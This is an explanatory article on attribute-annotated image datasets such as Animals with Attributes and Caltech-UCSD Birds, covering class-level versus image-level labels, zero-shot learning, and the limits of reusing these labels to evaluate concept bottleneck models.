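# Attribute-annotated image datasets and their reuse as benchmarks for concept-based interpretability

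## What attributes, class-attribute tables and concept bottleneck models are

An attribute-annotated image dataset is a collection of photographs with two kinds of label. One label names the category of the thing in the picture, such as a bird species. The others record describable properties, such as whether the thing has stripes, a black wing or a wooden surface. Between 2009 and 2012, computer-vision researchers released four such datasets: Animals with Attributes, aPascal/aYahoo, Caltech-UCSD Birds and SUN Attributes. A large part of their aim was to let computers recognise things from descriptions instead of examples. Since 2020, researchers have also used some of these datasets in interpretability research, which tries to make machine-learning models' predictions understandable to their users. They use the labels to train and test models that first predict the properties in a picture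 and then use those properties to predict the category.

### Attributes, concepts and two kinds of label

An attribute is a nameable property of an object or a scene. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) adds that attributes are useful because categories share them, as zebras and tigers share stripes. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009), the work behind aPascal/aYahoo, used shapes ("is cylindrical"), visible parts ("has wheel") and materials ("is furry"). For scenes, *The SUN Attribute Database* (Patterson, Xu and colleagues, 2014) included what people might do in a place and how enclosed it is. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009), which introduced Animals with Attributes, even allowed geographic information, which a photograph may not show. A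 dataset can record an attribute as present or absent, or as a number for how strongly it applies.

Interpretability researchers use "concept" to mean an attribute that they train or test a model to represent. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* by Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), a skin-cancer model might first predict the concept "streaks on the skin" and then use it to predict melanoma. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) separates concepts that people specify through annotations or descriptions from concepts that a method discovers without concept labels. The four attribute datasets are relevant to concepts specified through annotations.

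An attribute label can describe a whole class or a single image. A class-level label is a value that somebody assigns to the category and copies to every image of it. An image-level label comes from someone who looked at that particular image. For a photograph of a perched crow with a branch across its legs, the class-level label is "black legs", because crows have black legs, but the image-level label may well be "not visible". Such photographs are common, and *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) mentions perched birds behind branches as one source of variation within a species.

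Neither label is a mistake. The class-level label is a fact about crows and the image-level label is a fact about a picture. The bird dataset has room for the difference, because its annotators attached to each attribute a certainty score from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, print a photograph of just this kind, where the class-level labels include a leg colour that the annotator could not see. (CUB is the usual short name for the bird dataset.)

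Image-level labels can also record variation within a category. Some canyons contain water and others do not, and Patterson and colleagues object that category-level labels lose this difference. Farhadi and colleagues built a system that compared the attributes typical of a class with those it detected in one image, and reported unexpected differences, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing. That comparison needs both kinds of label. Averaging image-level labels over a category gives class-level ones, but the image-level labels cannot be recovered from the average, because it does not show which crow had hidden legs.

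### Class-attribute tables and zero-shot learning

A class-attribute table records class-level labels, with one row per category and one column per attribute. Here is a made-up example for three birds. The chough is a relative of the crow with a red bill and red legs, and the robin is the European robin.

| | Black wings | Black legs | Red bill | Red breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
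| Chough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Such tables were attractive because labelled images existed for very few of the world's tens of thousands of kinds of object, as Lampert and colleagues pointed out. They proposed training attribute detectors on the categories that do have photographs, then describing each new category by its attributes alone. The alpine chough has black wings, red legs and a yellow bill, so its row in the table above would be 1, 0, 0, 0. A program with working detectors for the four attributes could pick out an alpine chough without any training photographs of one. Researchers call this zero-shot learning, and it needs only one row of the table for each new category.

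The method of Lampert and colleagues, Direct Attribute Prediction, turns this into a formula. In the version that Xian and colleagues tested, the predicted category for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_{ym} \mid x)}{p(a_{ym})}$$

where $M$ is the number of attributes and $a_{ym}$ is the table's entry for category $y$ and attribute $m$. The numerator is the probability, according to the detector, that the image has that value of the attribute. The denominator is how common the value is among the training categories, so a match on a rare attribute counts for more. The program computes the product for every candidate row and picks the largest.

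Labelling classes also takes less work than labelling individual images. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) assumes attribute labels for classes only, and gives the saving in hand-labelling as the advantage over methods that need them for images. The class-attribute table for Animals with Attributes has 50 rows and 85 columns, or 4,250 entries, while labelling each of its 30,475 images separately would have required about 2.6 million.

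### Concept bottleneck models

The model at the centre of the datasets' second career has a similar two-step shape. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as a composition of two functions:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The function $g$ takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each of $k$ concepts. The function $f$ takes those $k$ scores and returns a category. The image affects the category only through the scores, which form the bottleneck. A network that predicts both the concepts and the category from the same internal features is not a CBM, because changing its score for "black legs" would not change the predicted species.

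Koh and colleagues present the design as a return to an old idea and count the 2009 work on animals among its early versions. But the second step in a CBM is usually another trained component, whereas Direct Attribute Prediction takes it straight from the class-attribute table. An ordinary image classifier needs little change to become a CBM. The developer resizes one layer to $k$ units and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept label.

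Training needs triples of an image $x$, its concept labels $c$ and its category $y$, along with two measures of error, $L_C$ for the concepts and $L_Y$ for the category. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training with them.

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ separately learns to predict the category from the true concept labels. $f$ receives the imperfect scores from $g$ only at test time. When concept labels are assigned per class, every image of a crow has the same labels, so the training data for $f$ is just the class-attribute table with its rows repeated.

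Sequential training starts with the same $g$ but then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, so $f$ can adapt to $g$'s errors.

Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The sum runs over images $i$ and concepts $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the category. A large $\lambda$ approximates sequential training, while the model approaches an ordinary classifier that ignores the concept labels as $\lambda$ nears zero. At intermediate values, the scores can differ from the concept labels where that helps to predict the category.

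Work on these models often uses three measurements, and we can define them using the three birds. Suppose $g$ gives the following scores to three test photographs, the first of which shows the crow behind its branch. For each row of the table, $f$ adds up the differences between that row and the photograph's four scores, then chooses the row with the smallest total.

| Photograph | Black wings | Black legs | Red bill | Red breast | Predicted bird |
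|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow, legs hidden | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Chough |
| Chough | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Chough |
| Robin | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Robin |

Task accuracy is the share of images whose category the model predicts correctly, here two out of three. The model misclassifies the crow image because the image's scores are closer to the chough row (a total difference of 0.9) than to the crow row (1.5).

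Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs for which the predicted concept matches the label. If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the predictions disagree with the class-attribute table on three of the twelve pairs: the crow's legs, the crow's bill and the robin's legs. Concept accuracy is 9 out of 12, or 75%. But the crow's legs are behind a branch. If the labels came from an annotator who saw no legs and marked "black legs" as absent, the score of 0.4 would count as correct, and concept accuracy would be 83% with no change in the model.

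An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with its supposed true value and recomputes the category. For example, someone who sees that the crow's bill is not red can change that score from 0.7 to 0. The total difference from the crow row then falls to 0.8 and the difference from the chough row rises to 1.6, so the prediction changes to "crow". As a practical use, Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur on an X-ray is an artefact, corrects that one value and gets a revised diagnosis. Because an intervention changes only values inside the model, it tests how the prediction depends on the concept score and leaves open whether the property causes anything in the world.

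In their experiments, an oracle makes the corrections instead of a radiologist or birdwatcher. In practice, the program copies the true values from the dataset's labels, so the kind of label matters again. If the program sets "black legs" to its class-level value of 1 in the crow photograph, the prediction also changes to "crow" (0.9 against 1.5), even though nobody could have supplied that value by looking at the photograph.

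Koh and colleagues argue that interventions are meaningful to the extent that the predicted concepts match the true ones, and that concept accuracy on new images can estimate this. The argument is sound if the labels are the true concepts of each image. For the birds, however, they used class-level labels, which they obtained by majority vote over the image-level labels.

### The four datasets and their second use

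Xian and colleagues list the sizes of all four datasets, and each dataset's own paper or web page explains who did the labelling. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (Institute of Science and Technology Austria, 2009), the web page for Animals with Attributes, credits the class-attribute table to earlier work in cognitive science. The other three datasets relied on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

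| Dataset | Year | Images | Classes | Attributes | Who labelled | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 2009 | 30,475 | 50 animals | 85 | People whose associations cognitive scientists had already recorded | The class |
| aPascal/aYahoo | 2009 | 15,339 (cropped objects) | 32 kinds of object | 64 | Mechanical Turk workers | The single object |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 2011 | 11,788 | 200 species | 312 | Mechanical Turk workers | The image |
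| SUN Attributes | 2012 | 14,340 | 717 kinds of scene | 102 | Mechanical Turk workers, three labels for each image and attribute | The image |

ISTA (2017) released Animals with Attributes 2, a successor to the first dataset. It has 37,322 freely licensed photographs of the same 50 animals and uses the same class-attribute table. The new photographs required no new attribute labels because the labels had never depended on the photographs.

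Zero-shot learning was the main reason for creating Animals with Attributes and one of several reasons for creating the other datasets. Farhadi and colleagues also wanted to describe familiar objects and point out what is unusual about them. Patterson and colleagues wanted to describe scenes without forcing each into one category. Wah and colleagues wanted better methods for telling similar bird species apart and finding the parts of a bird, and they listed attribute-based recognition as another use of their dataset.

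Interpretability researchers adopted these datasets partly because there were few others. Skirzyński and colleagues note that a task with $m$ concepts needs $m$ times the annotation, and few people have paid for it. Of the 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 that they surveyed, 72 used the bird dataset and 22 used Animals with Attributes 2. Lampert and colleagues built Animals with Attributes to train attribute detectors, so it is a little too strong to say, as the survey does, that the datasets in this literature "were not originally designed for concept supervision". But the survey is right that the original labels had a different purpose. A table row can help a model recognise an unfamiliar species if it is true of the species as a rule, whereas a researcher checking whether a model's score for "black legs" comes from the legs in a picture has to know whether that picture shows any.

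When researchers reuse labels made for another purpose, what the labels can show depends first on how people produced them. The simplest case is the dataset whose annotators never looked at its photographs.

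## Labels given to a whole class in Animals with Attributes

The attribute labels in Animals with Attributes are much older than its photographs. They come from a table of animals and properties that psychologists compiled to study how people reason about animals.

### A table from the psychology of reasoning

ISTA credits the table to two works. In the earlier one, *Default Probability* (1991), Osherson, Stern and colleagues call a probability "default" if it comes neither from probabilities already known nor from frequencies or symmetry (the symmetry of a fair die, for example). For instance, most people who learn that cows have a certain acid in their blood can estimate how likely it is that horses have it too. Few know any relevant statistics, so they presumably think about how alike cows and horses are. Osherson and colleagues built a model that measured this likeness by the animals'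 features, and compared its predictions with the probabilities that undergraduates gave when asked to reason about mammals.

Such a model needs a list of features for every animal. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), people rated whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features. A researcher can use these ratings to calculate how similar two animals are, for instance by counting the features on which they differ. In the slides' example, evidence from less similar animals gives stronger support to a conclusion about all mammals. The conclusion that all mammals have an acid in their blood has a strength of 0.76 if cows, dolphins and squirrels have it, but only 0.17 if the evidence comes from cows, horses and rhinos, which are much more alike.

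This purpose helps explain the choice of features. Similarities in what two mammals eat and how they live are probably at least as relevant to their blood chemistry as similarities in colour. A psychologist had good reason to include "smelly" and "timid" without considering whether a camera could record them.

The second work, *Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model* (Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2006), presents a statistical model that finds groups of related things. One of its tests was to group objects and features, using a version of the animal table with 50 rows instead of 48. A note on the data from the University of Washington attributes the ratings "primarily" to Osherson's group, so the two extra rows probably came from someone else.

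Their version was also binary, with every entry either true or false. Kok and Domingos (2007), in *Statistical Predicate Invention*, reused it and counted 1,562 true entries out of 4,250 (37%), or about 31 attributes per animal. Animals with Attributes also includes numeric values. Converting numeric ratings to binary ones requires a cut-off, and the difference between a strong association and a moderate one is then lost. Xian and colleagues used the numeric values in their tests because earlier work had got worse results with binary ones.

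Lampert and colleagues turned the table into an image dataset by collecting photographs of the same 50 animals. Every photograph of an elephant gets its labels from the elephant row, so the 30,475 photographs have at most 50 different sets of attribute labels, and on average about 610 photographs share each set.

### What a class-level label asserts

Sources differ on what the table's entries mean. According to the MIT slides, people rated whether an animal "had" a feature. Lampert and colleagues describe the table as a record of how strongly people associate attributes with animals. *Animals with Attributes 2 dataset*, the catalogue entry by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2024), describes it as a binary matrix "indicating whether an animal possesses each feature".

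These are different claims. People may associate a property with an animal because it is distinctive, even if many individuals lack it, and they can also be wrong about animals. A moderate rating is especially hard to interpret, since it might mean that some individuals have the property, that all of them have it to a small degree, or that the raters did not think of it as typical. A rating of 60 out of 100 would not mean that 60% of elephants have the property, let alone that 60% of elephant photographs show it. The description by Lampert and colleagues is the safest of the three because a survey of people's opinions is enough to support it.

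Even if every rating is correct for its class, copying it to a photograph also assumes that the animal shown has the attribute. "Elephants have tusks" is a statement about a kind, and people accept many such statements despite exceptions. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2009), in *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences*, call the step from a kind to one of its members a default inference. This is a sensible way to guess whether an unseen elephant has tusks, but when there is a photograph, you could look at it instead.

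The MIT slides list "tusks" among the elephant's features. Calves and most female Asian elephants have no visible tusks, but every photograph of one in the dataset still gets the elephant's label. That label is false of the animal itself, whereas the label for the crow whose legs were behind a branch was still true of the bird.

Labels for behaviour can be wrong for individual photographs, both when a class has the label and when it lacks it. One attribute is "swims", which Kok and Domingos illustrate with the dolphin. Otters swim too, but a photograph of an otter asleep on a riverbank has the same labels as one taken underwater. Elephants are also good swimmers, but "swims" is not on the slides' list for the elephant. With those labels, a photograph of an elephant crossing a deep river would be labelled as showing an animal that does not swim. If a model gave that photograph a high score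 for "swims", anyone checking the score against the table would record a mistake.

Colour labels are usually more reliable, but elephants cover themselves in dust and mud, and one covered in red earth still has the label "grey".

### Properties that a photograph cannot show

The 25 features that the slides list for the elephant show how mixed the attributes are. The table below sorts them by whether a person could check them in a photograph. Most of the names are bare words, such as "bush" and "ground", so reading those two as places where elephants live takes some interpretation.

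| Can a photograph show it? | Elephant attributes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Usually, if the whole adult animal is in view | Grey, hairless, tough skin, bulbous, long legs, tail, tusks, muscular, four-legged | 9 |
| Sometimes, depending on the moment and the surroundings | Big, chewing teeth, walks, eats vegetation, grazes, lives in bush, lives in jungle, lives on the ground, lives in groups | 9 |
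| No | Smelly, slow, strong, inactive, from the Old World, timid, smart | 7 |

Only nine of the 25 are properties that a clear photograph normally shows. A few of the others are debatable. "Big" is in the middle row because an elephant's size is hard to judge without something beside it for scale, and a resting elephant could arguably count as evidence of "inactive". Including those two would raise the total only to 11. The proportions will differ for other animals, since the list contains only what raters thought true of elephants.

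The attributes in the middle row are the most awkward to use as descriptions of images. A photograph of an elephant herd in a forest clearing shows "group" and perhaps "jungle", while one of a lone elephant in a zoo shows neither, yet both photographs have both labels. The dataset does not record which photographs show the attributes. With "smelly", a researcher can at least decide in advance that no photograph shows it.

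A program can still learn to predict "smelly" from photographs by training on many pictures of animals with and without that label and picking up any visual differences between the two groups. Animals that people consider smelly may tend to have heavy bodies, for example, or to stand in mud. The program's score for a new photograph then measures how much it resembles the pictures of smelly animals, and the score can be accurate without any evidence of smell.

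The same thing can happen with visible attributes. Suppose elephants and walruses were the only tusked animals in the training set. A detector could then match the "tusks" label perfectly by recognising the two animals by their general shape, and it would give a tuskless elephant calf the same high score as an adult with tusks. If a second attribute also applied only to those two animals, its labels would be identical to the "tusks" labels on every training image, so a program could not learn from training to distinguish the two attributes.

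### Why the table suited zero-shot learning

None of this was a serious defect for zero-shot learning, the purpose Lampert and colleagues had in mind. Researchers usually trained a model on 40 of the animals and tested it on the other ten. The model received only the attribute rows for those ten, so each row had to describe the species in general. Writing the rows from the test photographs would have defeated the purpose of the test.

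The rows are also easy to supply, since someone who knows an animal can fill in its 85 values from memory. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013), in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*, the journal version of the 2009 work, point out that a program can learn to detect attributes from unrelated image collections.

A detector can also be useful in this test without recognizing the attribute itself, because the final score counts correctly named animals, not correctly detected attributes. A new animal that looks like the grazing animals in the training set may well be a grazer, so a detector that relies on this resemblance will help to identify it even from a photograph in which it is lying down. Similarly, a detector for "ocean" might respond to blue water in the background, which would be useful evidence for a whale but misleading for a polar bear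 photographed beside a pool.

Non-visual attributes are therefore reasonable to include in a zero-shot system, because they give rows more ways to differ and many of them correlate with an animal's appearance. But a good zero-shot result is evidence only that the detectors' scores, taken together, help to tell species apart. The "timid" detector may still not detect timidity, a possibility that became more important once researchers began to test concept bottleneck models on the same labels.

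### New photographs for the same table

The original dataset's main practical problem was copyright. Its photographs were not licensed for redistribution, so the public files instead contained measurements that existing programs had extracted from them. Xian and colleagues explain that this became a serious limitation because image-recognition networks were improving quickly, and researchers need the photographs themselves to run a new network.

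For the replacement, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), the team gathered new photographs in 2016 from public sources such as Flickr and Wikipedia and made sure that none were in the original dataset. The number of photographs per animal ranges from 100 for the mole to 1,645 for the horse.

The new dataset kept the old table, which made it what ISTA calls a drop-in replacement. Researchers could run existing methods on it without changing the classes or attributes, and could compare the results with older ones. Two image datasets rarely have the same attributes, but these did, so Xian and colleagues could train a method on one set of photographs and test it on the other. Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP), the method introduced in the previous section, scored 44.1% when they trained and tested it on the old photographs and 44.2% when they tested the same model on the new ones. Across 12 methods,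 switching the test photographs in this way never changed a score by more than 2.3 percentage points.

Xian and colleagues conclude that AwA2 is a good replacement for the original dataset, and these results support that conclusion for zero-shot learning. However, the results do not test whether the attribute labels fit the photographs. Both datasets use the same labels for each class, so a label that fits the photographs badly in one will probably fit them badly in the other, and the scores will still agree.

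### Test animals that were not really new

ISTA's page for AwA2 also has a warning about using pretrained networks. Most methods of the time started with a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Xian and colleagues used one trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories, and found that those categories included six of the ten test animals in the original split: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.

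The zero-shot programs were not themselves trained on labelled photographs of these animals, but the network that supplied their image features had been trained on many such photographs to tell the animals apart. Xian and colleagues consider this a violation of the zero-shot condition, because training the network is part of training the whole system. They proposed a new split, also with 40 training and ten test animals, in which no test animal is among the 1,000 categories. ISTA tells users of pretrained features to use only this split.

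All 13 methods that Xian and colleagues tested on AwA2 did worse on the proposed split, by 16 percentage points on average. The following table gives the results for five of them. A random guess among ten animals would be right 10% of the time.

| Method | How it uses the attribute table | Original split | Proposed split | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | Predicts each attribute separately, then finds the best row | 58.7% | 46.1% | 12.6 |
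| SSE | Describes images and new animals as mixtures of the training animals | 67.5% | 61.0% | 6.5 |
| CMT | Maps image features to rows with a small neural network | 66.3% | 37.9% | 28.4 |
| SAE | Maps image features to attribute values from which it can reconstruct the features | 80.7% | 54.1% | 26.6 |
| GFZSL | Predicts from a row what an animal's image features should be | 79.3% | 63.8% | 15.5 |

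The change also affected the ranking of the 13 methods. SAE fell from first on the original split to eighth on the proposed one, so a researcher choosing a method by the old scores could easily have chosen badly.

Some of the fall may have occurred because the new test animals are harder to recognise. But within the original split, Xian and colleagues found that every method did better on the overlapping animals than on the others. In the bird dataset, where only one of the 50 original test species was among the ImageNet categories, DAP's score rose slightly, from 37.5% to 40.0%, when they changed the split. These results make the overlap the most likely main cause of the fall. Later work such as *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) adopted the proposed split for the same reason.

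The scores on the proposed split are still well above chance, so the psychologists' table does help programs recognise animals they have never seen. In the tests above, the program chooses only among the ten new animals. Xian and colleagues also ran a harder test in which it chooses among all 50, as it would have to in practice. DAP then identified 84.7% of new photographs of the training animals and 0.0% of photographs of the new ones. The best of the other methods scored only 17.1% on the new animals.

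When DAP was given a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, its scores almost always best matched the row of an animal from training. If its detectors had measured the 85 attributes accurately, the best match should have been the photographed animal's own row. The mismatch could have several causes, including the way DAP combines its scores, but we would expect it if the detectors had learned to recognise the 40 training animals and output the attributes that go with them.

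## Labels given to each image in Caltech-UCSD Birds

The attribute labels for birds, unlike those in the animal table, come from people who looked at each photograph. Most of these people were probably not birdwatchers, and the questions they answered came from a website for identifying birds. Both choices make sense given the program the dataset's makers were building.

### Questions for someone who cannot name the bird

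The program was meant to identify birds with a user's help. Almost anyone can see whether a bird's belly is white, even though few people can recognise a myrtle warbler. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, a 2011 conference paper by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes how the program analyses the photograph, then repeatedly picks the question expected to give the most information for the time it takes to answer. The user either clicks on a part of the bird or answers yes or no about an attribute. Without a user, the program identified only 10.3% of the test birds correctly.

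The program needs estimates of how often people give each answer for each species, including wrong answers. If 90% of people who see a photograph of a crow say its wings are black, and 20% of people who see a robin do, a "yes" to black wings multiplies the odds of crow against robin by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). Mistakes make an answer less informative, but the program accounts for them correctly as long as its percentages are realistic.

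Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, estimate these percentages from the stored answers of Mechanical Turk workers. For attribute $i$ and species $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{ic} = \frac{\beta\,\hat{p}_i + n_{ic}}{\beta + n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of photographs of the species, $n_{ic}$ is the number of those where the worker answered yes, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of yes answers across all species. The constant $\beta$ pulls the estimate towards that overall share, which matters most for species with few photographs. With $\beta = 10$ and an overall share of 10%, a species with yes answers for 45 of its 60 photographs would get an estimate of 66% instead of 75%.

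Branson and colleagues use one symbol for an attribute's true value and another for a user's perception of it. The stored labels record perceptions, which were sufficient for their program. Researchers who train concept bottleneck models on the same labels treat them as true values.

### The 2010 and 2011 versions

Welinder, Branson and colleagues released the first version of the dataset, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, in 2010. It already had 200 species, and every photograph came with a box around the bird, a rough outline and attribute labels. The 2011 version, which interpretability researchers use, has almost twice as many photographs and adds the locations of the bird's parts.

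To make Caltech-UCSD Birds, Wah and colleagues took a list of species from an online field guide and searched Flickr for photographs of each one. They showed each photograph to several Mechanical Turk workers, who filtered out unsuitable ones. This left 11,788 photographs, with about 60 for most species. Workers then drew a box around each bird, marked its parts and answered questions about its attributes.

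The table compares the two versions. The figures for the first come from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue and Belongie's slides, *Visipedia Tool Ecosystem for Dataset Curation and Annotation*.

| | 2010 version | 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6,033 | 11,788 |
| Training and test photographs | 3,000 and 3,033 | 5,994 and 5,794 |
| Attribute questions | 25 | 28 |
| Answer options (binary attributes) | 288 | 312 |
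| Workers answering each attribute question | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| Labelled parts | None | 15 |

For each of the 15 parts, which include the beak and the tail, five workers either clicked on the part or reported that it was not visible. The dataset uses the median of their clicks as the part's location, so one careless worker has little effect. If five workers click at horizontal positions 210, 214, 215, 219 and 640, the median is 215, whereas the average is about 300, far from where four of them clicked. Researchers later used these locations to check which area of an image a model relies on to predict a concept.

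### The attribute form and its certainty scores

The attribute questions came from whatbird.com, a site where visitors identify a bird by describing it. Belongie compares them to a dichotomous key, the series of questions with which biologists narrow an organism down to its species. The question about belly colour has 15 options and the one about overall shape has 14, such as "gull-like" and "duck-like". All 312 options are visual, so nothing like "smelly" or "timid" is among them, and most concern the colour, pattern or shape of one part. (Branson and colleagues count 29 questions for the same 312 options, while the 2011 report has 28.)

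Some questions allow only one answer. A bird has one overall shape, so a worker who chooses "duck-like" also marks the other 13 shapes as absent. Other questions allow several answers, because a wing, for example, can be both black and white. In an example from Branson and colleagues, a worker ticks both colours and adds that the answer is "definitely" right.

That last choice is the certainty score, which is 1 for "not visible", 2 for "guessing", 3 for "probably" and 4 for "definitely". Only the last three measure confidence. A worker who chooses "not visible" may be completely sure that a branch hides the crow's legs, so averaging the four scores would mix up doubt about the answer with the part not being visible.

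The scores reflect differences between photographs and between parts of a bird. Branson and colleagues show an ivory gull that got unambiguous answers for crown and eye colour but very uncertain ones for leg colour. A poor photograph of a whip-poor-will, a brown nocturnal bird, got many answers marked "guessing".

### One photograph in the released files

The dataset's readme, by Wah and colleagues, gives the format of every file. The following table uses that format with made-up values for the crow behind the branch.

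| File | Example line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| images.txt | 1700 crow_12.jpg | The file name of photograph 1700 |
| image_class_labels.txt | 1700 29 | The bird belongs to species 29 |
| train_test_split.txt | 1700 0 | The photograph is in the test set |
| bounding_boxes.txt | 1700 62 40 310 275 | Position, width and height of the box, in pixels |
| part_locs.txt | 1700 8 0 0 0 | Part 8, the left leg, is not visible |
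| part_click_locs.txt | 1700 8 205 290 1 3.1 | One worker clicked on a left leg anyway, after 3.1 seconds |
| image_attribute_labels.txt | 1700 270 0 1 6.2 | Attribute 270, black legs: absent, certainty 1, 6.2 seconds |

The first four files have one line for each photograph. The fifth has 15, one for each part, and the sixth has 75, because five workers marked each part. The seventh has 312, so each photograph has 406 lines in total.

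The last line in the table is the most likely to mislead. The presence column can only be 0 or 1, even when the legs are out of sight. A 0 can therefore mean either that the legs are another colour or that they weren't visible, and only the certainty score in the next column distinguishes the two. A program that reads only the presence column will treat this crow as not having black legs.

Another file describes species instead of photographs. It has 200 lines and 312 columns, and each entry is the percentage of the time that people thought the attribute was present in that species. Wah and colleagues compare its format to that of the class-attribute table in Animals with Attributes. The bird table, however, summarises answers about particular photographs.

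### One answer to each question

Sources seem to disagree about how many workers labelled each attribute. Koh and colleagues write that a single worker provided each label, but the 2011 report refers to annotations from "multiple MTurk users per training image". The readme describes the attribute file as having one line per "image/attribute/worker triplet", which would allow for several workers, but the lines have no column to identify the worker.

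In their conference paper, Wah and colleagues report that five workers marked the parts in each photograph and one worker answered the attribute questions. The phrase in the report is therefore true of a photograph's annotations as a whole, but not of its attribute labels. Anyone with the files can check this by counting lines. One worker per photograph gives 11,788 × 312, or about 3.7 million lines, and five would give over 18 million.

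One figure in the 2014 article shows five answers for each photograph and attribute, but these are most likely the older labels from the 2010 version. The figure covers 25 questions, the same number as that version, for which Belongie reports three to five answers each. If the figure does show the older labels, the makers stopped collecting repeated answers when they doubled the number of photographs.

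Without a second answer for each photograph, it is harder to tell how accurate the labels are. Suppose workers labelled the belly as red in 20 of a species' 60 photographs and as another colour in the rest. Perhaps a third of the photographed birds had redder bellies, or perhaps a third of the workers use the word "red" more freely. A second answer would help distinguish these explanations, because any disagreement between two workers about the same photograph would come from how they see or describe the bird.

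Wah and colleagues measured how far workers' clicks marking bird parts typically fell from the official locations, and used this distance as the unit of error for scoring programs. An average worker is therefore off by 1 unit, and the team's part detector was off by 2.47.

### Where the noise comes from

In the 2011 report, the dataset's makers warn that attributes and part locations are subject to more error and subjectivity than the species names.

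Workers' lack of bird knowledge is one source of labeling errors, although its effect depends on the task. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) asked Mechanical Turk workers to identify sparrows from 37 options, with example pictures of each. Even after combining ten workers' answers for each photograph, more than 30% of the results were wrong. The workers did as well as bird enthusiasts at clicking on parts of a bird.

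Recognising yellow takes no knowledge of birds, but a question about the colour of the crown is harder for someone who does not know that the crown is the top of the head. Branson and colleagues found that workers occasionally clicked on entirely the wrong part, so some colour labels probably describe the wrong part too. Workers' experience with birds varied. In the comments that Belongie collected, one worker reported being a birdwatcher and another said they had never really studied birds.

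Some options also overlap in meaning. Koh and colleagues give the example of a belly that one worker calls red and another calls rufous, which means reddish-brown. Both may be looking at the same colour. If each ticks a single option, their labels conflict on "red" and "rufous" but agree on the other 13 belly colours, which both leave blank. Counted option by option, they agree 87% of the time despite choosing different colours.

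When a question allows only one answer, workers must choose even if several options fit or none does. An albatross sitting on the water could pass for gull-like or duck-like, and whichever the worker picks, the dataset will record the other as absent. People can also differ consistently in how they apply a category. Belongie describes "schools of thought" among workers who were looking for ducks: some accepted only ducks, some included grebes (diving birds that resemble them), and some included geese as well. More careful work would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the workers define the category differently.

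Labels can be inconsistent when workers guess the attributes of hidden parts. If leaves partly cover a crow's legs, for example, one worker may reasonably guess "black" while another may just as reasonably choose "not visible".

A part can also lie outside the picture. If a close-up of a crow ends above its legs, the correct response is "not visible", but a worker who assumes that a black bird has black legs might tick "black". Branson and colleagues allowed for a similar mistake in their model of part clicks, which includes the chance that a user marks a missing part as visible and treats the resulting click as equally likely to land anywhere in the picture. A stray click is often easy to spot beside four others. The label "black legs" is much harder to catch because crows do have black legs, even though the photograph doesn't show them.

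Researchers can use the certainty scores to set aside answers marked "guessing" or "not visible", but this helps with only some of these problems. One worker can be certain that a belly is red while another is equally certain that it is rufous, and a worker who has confused the crown with the back of the neck would have no reason to report doubt.

### Errors in the species labels

The species labels are more reliable than the attributes, but some are wrong. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked the whole dataset for Van Horn and colleagues and found 494 photographs labelled with the wrong species. Of these, 242 showed another of the dataset's 200 species and 252 showed species not in the dataset. Van Horn and colleagues give the error rate as about 4.4%, but 494 out of 11,788 photographs is 4.2%.

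When an image has the wrong species name, its image-level attribute labels can still be right, because the worker who described the photograph did not need to know the species. Its class-level labels, however, come from the wrong row of the table. The table has no correct row for the 252 birds from species outside the dataset.

Van Horn and colleagues found that such errors do little harm in training. For 40 of the species, they trained one classifier on all 6,475 photographs from the Flickr search and another on the 5,257 that experts had confirmed. Each identified 78% of the birds in an expert-checked test set. The larger number of photographs seems to have made up for the errors.

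Errors in a test set matter more, because they change what the score measures. If the test photographs have the same error rate as the whole dataset, a program that identified every bird correctly would score only about 96%. In a small experiment by Branson and colleagues, expert birders scored around 93%. The researchers explained that birders often need a bird's song, behaviour or location as well. That is surely part of the reason, but the later count suggests that wrong labels may account for some of the missing seven points.

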